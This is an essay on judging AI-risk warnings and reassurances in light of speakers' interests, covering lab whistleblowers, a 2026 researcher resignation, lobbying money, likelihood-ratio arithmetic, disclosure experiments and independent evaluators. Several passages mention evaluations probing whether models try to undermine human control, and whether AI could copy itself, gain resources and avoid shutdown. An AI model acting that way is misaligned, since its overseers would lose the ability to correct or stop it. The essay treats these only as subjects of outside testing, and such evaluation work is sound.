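
In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks and have few obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they argued, because those laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

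- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- promise not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. In 2025, California passed a law that gives some protection to frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks and requires labs to disclose their safety plans.

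Ordinary confidentiality also keeps information from the public. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a friend at Anthropic who expected, partly from inside information, that AI would beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel thought that people who really believed this should publish their evidence. A lab has good commercial reasons to refuse, and publishing some details might also help its rivals go faster. But outsiders then can't check the rumour, which may overstate or understate the danger.

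### Hinton's departure from Google

Employees may hold back even if their employer doesn't tell them to. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, left Google in May 2023. The New York Times reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton then clarified that he had left to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", not to criticise the company. He thought Google had acted very responsibly.

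There is no sign that Google censored him. He seems to have considered its interests out of ordinary loyalty, much as the agents in the company-valuation experiment leaned towards their clients even when paid a flat fee. He was also 75 and said he was ready to retire, so wanting to speak was only part of the reason he left.

Leaving Google was easier for Hinton than it would have been for most people. Google had bought his small company a decade earlier for $44 million, and his reputation did not depend on his job. A 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage who felt the same discomfort would probably have stayed and said less.

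### OpenAI's economists

A lab can also choose which results to publish. In December 2025 Wired, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist who had left in September, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

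OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said its economists do rigorous work that helps the public understand AI's benefits and the disruption it may cause. The spokesperson also noted that the company had hired its first chief economist and widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was responsible for putting AI into the world.

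Kwon's position is defensible for a company, but it gives researchers a reason to delay a gloomy finding until somebody has a solution, while a cheerful finding can be published at once. That could bias OpenAI's published research the way selective publication biased the drug trials. However, Wired's report relied mostly on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company can compare what OpenAI published with what it held back. OpenAI had published uncomfortable results before. In 2023 its researchers helped estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers.

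### Political money

The technology industry also spends money to persuade politicians that strict rules are unnecessary. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin describe where things stood in mid-October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterm elections. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes the plans of a newer group, Innovation Council Action, which has the approval of the White House adviser David Sacks.

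| Group | Position | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | against strict regulation | $28.4 million | spending so far |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | against strict regulation | over $20 million | cash left |
| Innovation Council Action | "pro-innovation" | over $100 million | planned spending on Republicans |
| Tomorrow Together | for AI safety | $4 million | announced spending |
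| Public First, backed by Anthropic | for AI safety | $3 million | latest gift to a group supporting one candidate |
| Guardrails Alliance | for AI safety | $1.2 million | spending against Leading the Future's candidates |

The table mixes totals, plans and single gifts, so it can't show which side spent more overall. It does show why announced sums are poor evidence of actual funding. Leading the Future's spending and remaining cash came to about $50 million, roughly half of what it was supposed to have started with. Some of the difference may have gone on running costs, but Brockman also withdrew $25 million after OpenAI's own staff objected. Hashim and Irwin note that their newsletter's reporting reportedly helped cause that backlash, so they were involved in the dispute they describe.

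Much of this money pays for messages that don't strictly reassure people about AI. The newsletter Obsolete describes marketing agencies offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread a warning from Build American AI, Leading the Future's sister nonprofit, that China's progress in AI is a serious risk to Americans' safety. In advertisements, the super PAC's nonprofit arm asked lawmakers for standards that protect "kids, jobs, and IP" and let American companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

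This is probably because most voters want AI regulated, so telling them there is nothing to worry about would lose votes. A group that wants American labs to move quickly has a better chance of persuading them by warning them about China.

### When a warning costs something

Most of what people say about AI danger is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is something most people would not say or do unless they believed it, because they would lose too much.

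Suppose two employees each have $1 million in shares and would lose them by warning the public. One thinks AI may kill everyone and badly wants people to know. The other doesn't believe it but would enjoy being famous. If fame is worth $200,000 to the second, only the first will speak. If it is worth $2 million, both might, and giving up the shares would be very weak evidence that either believed the warning.

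Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2024 letter, is an unusually clear example. He left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign the agreement not to criticise it. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it all. He kept it because OpenAI backed down, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so the loss he expected is better evidence of his beliefs than the outcome.

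### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, and said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

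Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the researcher had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. The researcher feared that it would have to cut corners later, and thought that people there sometimes used excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify pressing on.

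Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If his dates are right, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company's listing. But *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, mentions a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed only six weeks. If he did stay only six weeks, he was more than four months from vesting, and the equity he gave up was less certain.

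The equity he gave up is good evidence that he wasn't advertising Anthropic for money, but weaker evidence against other motives. A researcher with his experience could probably find another well-paid job, and he gained an enormous audience. He also told Time magazine that he hoped to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, in a field where donors have plenty of money. Few people would call giving up the equity profitable, but attention or a sense of purpose could have been his reward.

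Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, but its effect on his incentives is less obvious. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI was also preparing a stock market listing. Coxon still stood to gain if frightening people raises the value of AI companies, but he would probably lose if his warning led to the temporary ban he had suggested. A loss seems more likely to me, since he had accused OpenAI of recklessness and investors rarely welcome a ban on improving a company's product.

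His sacrifice is evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people have given up a great deal for mistaken beliefs. A pretraining researcher knows how fast models are improving but has no special data on whether a superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about later models that would arise from AI improving itself.

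Hubinger's reply is in one respect better evidence than the resignation. Coxon claimed that senior people at the labs are privately afraid, and at first outsiders had only his word for it. Hubinger and Marks then confirmed at least part of this under their own names while still working at Anthropic. Axios' reporters also wrote that the dozens of people inside the companies they had been talking to for months sounded increasingly spooked.

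It is harder to say how much Hubinger risked with his reply. Telling the public that your employer has no plan for its main problem, weeks before it sells shares, would get people fired at many companies. But Dario Amodei soon told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so Hubinger may have known that his job was safe. paddo complains that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because Amodei wanted to pace development without halting it. This is a little harsh, since Amodei had a share listing to protect, but agreeing with a critic is certainly easier than doing what the critic asks.

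How much someone gives up to issue a warning doesn't seem to determine how many people hear it. Fortune (2026) compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who made a nearly identical complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. Leike was much more senior and had led a safety team there. paddo credits the difference to the insiders who confirmed what Coxon said, though the hacking incidents of that summer had also made the public more receptive.

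### Was it a planned campaign?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thinks journalists missed the real story. His *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) describes Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who went to work at the labs and then chose his moment. Goertzel reports that in 2021 Coxon had a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London centre for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. Coxon is also said to have received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, though Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip".

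Somebody clearly planned the announcement. paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. But people often brief the press before an announcement, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and doing so is little evidence of whether they are sincere.

The earlier scholarship matters more. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was already worried in 2021 or 2022, and so resembles Carla, who held her view before anyone paid her for it. His fears would then be more likely to be sincere, and Goertzel says they seem "heartfelt". But his resignation would be weaker evidence about the labs, because he may have left with roughly the opinion he arrived with. If a sceptic had joined OpenAI and come out terrified, that would suggest that something inside had changed her mind.

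Goertzel has his own stake, since he wants to build the kind of AI that Coxon wants to delay. Other critics had closer ties to the industry. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or AI safety a project of the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned.

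Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports, including Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. But Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype. A link to a company doesn't show that the company paid for the tweets, and one would expect a spike in tweets after any post that more than 100 million people had seen.

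Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against the AI industry's conduct, and he studied only the backlash to Coxon's thread. He accepts that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI. To show that the backlash was unusually dependent on money from groups with a stake in the debate, he would need to use the same method to collect the accounts that promoted the thread and trace who pays them.

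## How readers can correct for a speaker's interests

Many attacks on people who warn about AI assume that a warning must be false if the speaker profits from it. People use the same argument against reassurances, for example that Jensen Huang must be wrong to put the chance of doomsday at zero because Nvidia sells AI chips.

A claim isn't false just because the speaker profits from it. If it were, Anthropic's warnings would show that AI is safe and Huang's reassurance would show that it is dangerous, which can't both be true.

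A speaker's motive is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A listener who gives the claim no weight should believe what she believed before hearing it. For example, a man who sells smoke alarms on commission will tell every homeowner that the house could burn down, so a homeowner learns almost nothing from him about whether her wiring is safe or dangerous.

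*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that readers can learn a little from AI executives' motives about how far to trust the executives, but nothing about how smart machines would behave. It argues that readers should judge the technical arguments instead.

That is good advice for anyone who can follow the arguments. Most people can't check them, and experts who have studied them disagree, so readers have to rely partly on testimony. The supplement also relies on testimony, citing a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI kills us all at about 15% when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. It's reasonable to cite them, and therefore also to ask what each of them gains. Khan had no AI product to sell, but regulators can gain powers when people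 believe in a danger.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a lab announces that its new model could take over most hospitals' computer networks by itself. Before the announcement, a reader gave this claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If the claim is true, the lab will very probably make it (a probability of 0.9). But the lab also gains customers by sounding powerful, so it might well make the claim even if it is false (0.6).

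The likelihood ratio is how much more likely a speaker is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the reader's odds of 1 to 19 by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | The reader's 5% becomes |
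|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a lab that gains by it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| A warning the lab would give regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| Silence from the lab in the first row | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1% |
| A costly act, such as giving up valuable shares to warn people | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 34% |
| Ten independent warnings like the first | | | 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 58 | 75% |
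| Ten warnings that repeat one source | | | 1.5 | 7% |

I made up all of these inputs, so only the pattern matters. Even the most self-interested warning in the table leaves the reader's estimate at 5%, where it began. A warning would lower her estimate only if the lab were more likely to give it when it was false than when it was true. That can happen, as when a poker player bluffs on a weak hand and stays quiet on a strong one, but a critic who thinks a lab is bluffing needs more evidence than the fact that it profits from the warning.

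A lab that likes to sound powerful has a reason to warn about what its AI could do, so its silence about a danger is stronger evidence than a warning would be. If such a lab does not warn about a danger to hospitals, it probably has none to report.

The ratio of 10 for a costly act is easy to misuse, because giving up shares mainly shows that someone believes the warning. Suppose employees who believe it are 20 times as likely to resign as those who don't (20% against 1%). Suppose also that 60% of employees would believe it if the danger were real, and 10% if it weren't. One employee's resignation would then have a ratio of about 4, which would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to 18%. If the same share of employees would believe the warning either way, the resignation would not be evidence about the danger, however much it cost the employee.

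We also tend to hear about particular researchers because they resigned. In an imaginary lab with 1,000 researchers, each has a 1% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. A resignation by a researcher picked in advance is therefore 10 times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one of the thousand resigns is nearly 100% if the danger is real and 63% if it isn't, so it is only 1.6 times as likely. The number of resignations is more informative, since we would expect ten if the danger is real and one if it isn't. A reader who learned of Jacob Coxon's resignation from the headlines should therefore ask how many of his colleagues could have done the same and didn't.

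Real warnings usually fall between the last two rows of the table. If ten experts rely on three separate investigations, the reader should count about three warnings, which would put her estimate at 15%. Colleagues at one lab who have seen the same unpublished test are closer to one source than to ten.

### Where real numbers could come from

A speaker's record is the best source for estimating how much weight a warning deserves. A reader could list all of a lab's models, note which ones the lab called dangerous, and look up what outside testers found. If the lab warned about nine of ten models that turned out to be dangerous and six of ten that didn't, it was 1.5 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as about one that wasn't. Few labs have released enough models for this to work well. One case is Claude Mythos Preview, where outside tests partly confirmed the warning. For human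 extinction there are no cases, so a reader can only try several plausible values for the ratio and see whether her conclusion changes.

Stockbroking has much better records. Analysts at investment banks recommend shares to the public while their employers seek business from the same companies. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, cites research showing that analysts gave about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s, and 50 for every "sell" by the end of the decade.

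If analysts issue 50 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", a "buy" is almost no evidence that a share will do well. Leaving aside "hold" recommendations, analysts say "buy" about 98% of the time. If half of all shares will do well and analysts recommend every one of them, they must also recommend 96% of the bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.04. A "buy" should therefore raise an investor's estimate of the chance that a share will do well from 50% to at most 51%. In 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed the energy company Enron still rated it "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

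Professional investors seem to know this. Malmendier and Shanthikumar, in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, a study whose final version appeared in 2007, used records of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to see how people responded to recommendations:

- After a "buy", large traders did nothing unusual and small traders bought.
- After a "hold", large traders sold and small traders did nothing unusual.
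- Large traders gave less weight to praise from analysts whose banks had ties to the company. Small traders treated all analysts alike.

The large traders in effect treated each recommendation as one step lower than stated, while the small traders took it literally and did worse than the market as a result. Large trades mostly come from institutions and small ones from individuals, but trade size is an imperfect guide because a fund can split a big order into small ones.

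A reader who knows how a speaker usually talks can adjust for exaggeration in that speaker's claims about AI. If a lab calls every release a turning point, she can take the phrase to mean only that the lab has released a new model.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, distinguished sincere optimism from strategic distortion by comparing analysts' recommendations with the earnings forecasts the same analysts issued at the same time. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants to please small investors and the company's managers can inflate the recommendation, which small investors follow, while keeping the forecast realistic for professional investors. They concluded that much of the distortion was strategic.

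Readers can compare what AI executives tell different audiences. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book contrasts Sam Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI with the concerns he listed for Congress in 2023, which were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He signed the extinction statement soon after testifying, so it seems more likely that he toned the danger down for Congress than that he had changed his mind since 2015.

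### Why disclosure disappoints

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort, and nobody has to give up the interest.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosing an adviser's interest helps listeners correct for it. They asked 147 students to play advisers or listeners. The advisers examined six jars of coins up close and wrote down a suggested value for each. The listeners saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and then guessed the jar's value. Listeners always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the listener was accurate, while others earned more when the listener guessed too high.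 In one group, a note in large type under the suggestion told the listener that the adviser would earn more if the listener guessed too high.

All advisers also gave a private estimate, which earned them money if it was accurate. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
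|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Cain and colleagues found that advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates when the listener wasn't told about the conflict, and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. They suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect listeners to discount the advice, and because they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

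Listeners marked the advice down by about $2.50 more, but the advice had gone up by $4. They made larger errors and earned less.

The experiment was flawed because almost everyone underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a listener closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents below the true average, although individual guesses were further off. The extra discounting was also small enough that it could have been due to chance.

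Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment that avoided much of this. Its 261 participants judged the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses fairly well. Each adviser kept the same listener for all four houses and had to handwrite the disclosure. This time listeners discounted the advice by a clear margin, but advisers again exaggerated most when they had disclosed their interest.

In further studies, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) again found that listeners didn't discount enough to make up for the worse advice. Showing them biased and unbiased advice side by side helped.

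People have trouble ignoring a number they have heard, even when they are warned about it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Beforehand they saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference. A reader who hears "70% chance of extinction" and then learns that the speaker has a book to sell will probably still estimate a higher risk than if she had never heard the number.

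Later experiments disagree about how much harm disclosure does. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some found benefits, especially when advisers faced penalties or listeners got feedback. Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection is serious for AI, where most of the bias is probably sincere. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin-jar task again but let advisers build reputations. They too found that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

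AI researchers should still say who pays them. Large traders on the stock exchange evidently used what they knew about analysts' employers, and journalists can do the same with researchers' funders. But an ordinary reader who sees "I own shares in the company" doesn't know how much to discount the researcher's claims, and will probably discount them too little.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone without the speaker's interests can also check the claim. This is still rare in AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations at some length, but that doesn't show that anyone else had checked their claims. The sample is small, and Navaie, who coded the papers alone, was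 proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem. Even so, he calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above 28%.

Frontier labs began giving outsiders access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

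METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work on more restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither. This is limited reassurance, because readers never see the reviews that a company vetoes. If a company blocked three critical reviews out of ten, the reviewers who wrote the other seven could all truthfully report that the company had changed nothing in theirs.

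Under the new arrangement, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

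METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and publishing such information would probably not make AI safer. But outsiders now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. I think that is an improvement, because METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

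METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up was considerable but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its best guess was a factor of just under 2. It thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but that a speed-up of more than 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

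The public sentence was probably true, and the numerical difference is tiny, but leaving out the doubt made the public version more reassuring. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

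METR's reassurance is more informative than that of an evaluator who approves everything, because METR has also reported unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its reassuring conclusion about AI that automates research.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months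 looking for signs that models try to undermine human control.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can't verify this from the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined. Few people read carefully enough to learn something from that.

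Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but other evaluators who hoped for such an offer might behave differently.

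Both labs can still decide which evaluators to invite back. An evaluator that takes no money from a lab may depend on it for access, which is almost as valuable as funding to a group that studies unreleased models.

### Forecasts and adversarial collaboration

Evaluators can check claims about existing models by testing them. For claims about the future, readers can ask for forecasts with dates and probabilities, then check whether the speaker is well calibrated. Forecasting tournaments also give speakers a reason to be accurate, even when other incentives favor alarming or reassuring people.

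The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, who argued in teams for about four months and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as skilled forecasters did, and the debate barely brought the two groups closer. Nobody could be paid after correctly forecasting extinction, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded people partly for predicting what others would say, which may encourage people to guess the conventional answer.

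Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The specialists had given AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the skilled forecasters had given it 2%. AI did reach that standard, which favours the specialists by a factor of about four, though both groups were badly wrong. The institute checked such questions in 2025 and found no clear link between people's accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so a reader can't yet use the tournament's results to decide whose p(doom) to believe.

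In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for events that would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

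A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. The ten independent warnings in the earlier table have a combined ratio of only 58. The most useful question the participants found was whether an outside evaluator such as METR would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected even the answer to close only a small part of the gap. The deadline is more than three years away, and the result may depend on what the labs allow evaluators to see and publish.

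The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how fast things will happen.

This is some of the best evidence that interests don't explain the whole disagreement about AI danger. The participants had plenty of time, read the other side's case and had no audience to impress, yet their final estimates still differed more than a hundredfold. But many of the worried participants worked on AI risk, so their careers may have shaped their views long before the project began.

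### Paying for an answer without choosing it

The strongest evidence that independent funding helps comes from an experiment on pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on soot and dust when the true share was 59%.

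For a random group of factories, the researchers had a central fund pay auditors a fixed fee, assigned the auditors at random, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat visits.

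AI labs could pay into a similar fund and let someone else choose the evaluator, though OpenAI and Anthropic now choose their own. A model's intentions are harder to measure than smoke, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to assign at random. Repeat checks seem easier to copy than random assignment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Her company was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point is sound, because a second team that repeats a test can catch bias in the first team's work.

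### A checklist

Here are six questions to ask about any claim, applied to two invented examples. In the first, a lab warns that its new model can take over the networks of most hospitals, so it will sell the model only to selected customers. In the second, a software company reassures people that its AI agents can't escape human control and won't for at least a decade.

| Question | The lab's warning | The company's reassurance |
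|---|---|---|
| Could anyone prove it wrong? | yes, by testing the model on copies of hospital networks | partly: "can't" is testable now, but the forecast has no probability |
| Who gains if people believe it? | the lab, which looks powerful | the company, which wants customers and light regulation |
| Would the speaker say it anyway? | quite possibly: it also warned about an earlier model that proved harmless | almost certainly: it says this about every product |
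| What did it cost to say? | a few months of lost sales | nothing |
| Who has checked? | a government institute, which took over six of ten test networks | consultants whose report the company could veto |
| How many separate sources are there? | two: the lab and the institute (nine newspapers repeated the lab) | one, plus the consultants |

Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability for each danger. The lab's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as before. If the institute had a 0.8 chance of getting its result when the warning is true and a 0.1 chance when it is false, its test has a likelihood ratio of 8. Together, the warning and the test raise her estimate to 39%, and the newspapers add nothing. That is easily high enough to justify a hospital updating its software this week, and the update is probably worthwhile regardless.

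Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's AI agents are dangerous, and the company then says they are safe. The company would be nearly as likely to say this if the agents were dangerous (0.8) as if they were safe (0.95), so her estimate falls only to 4.2%. Consultants then publish a clean report, which the company had the power to veto. She might have a 0.7 chance of seeing such a report even if the agents were dangerous, compared with 0.9 if they were safe, so her estimate falls only to 3.3%. If the consultants had been free to publish bad news, the 0.7 might have been 0.3, and the same report would have lowered her estimate to 1.5%. A company whose agents really are safe therefore has a good reason to give up its veto.
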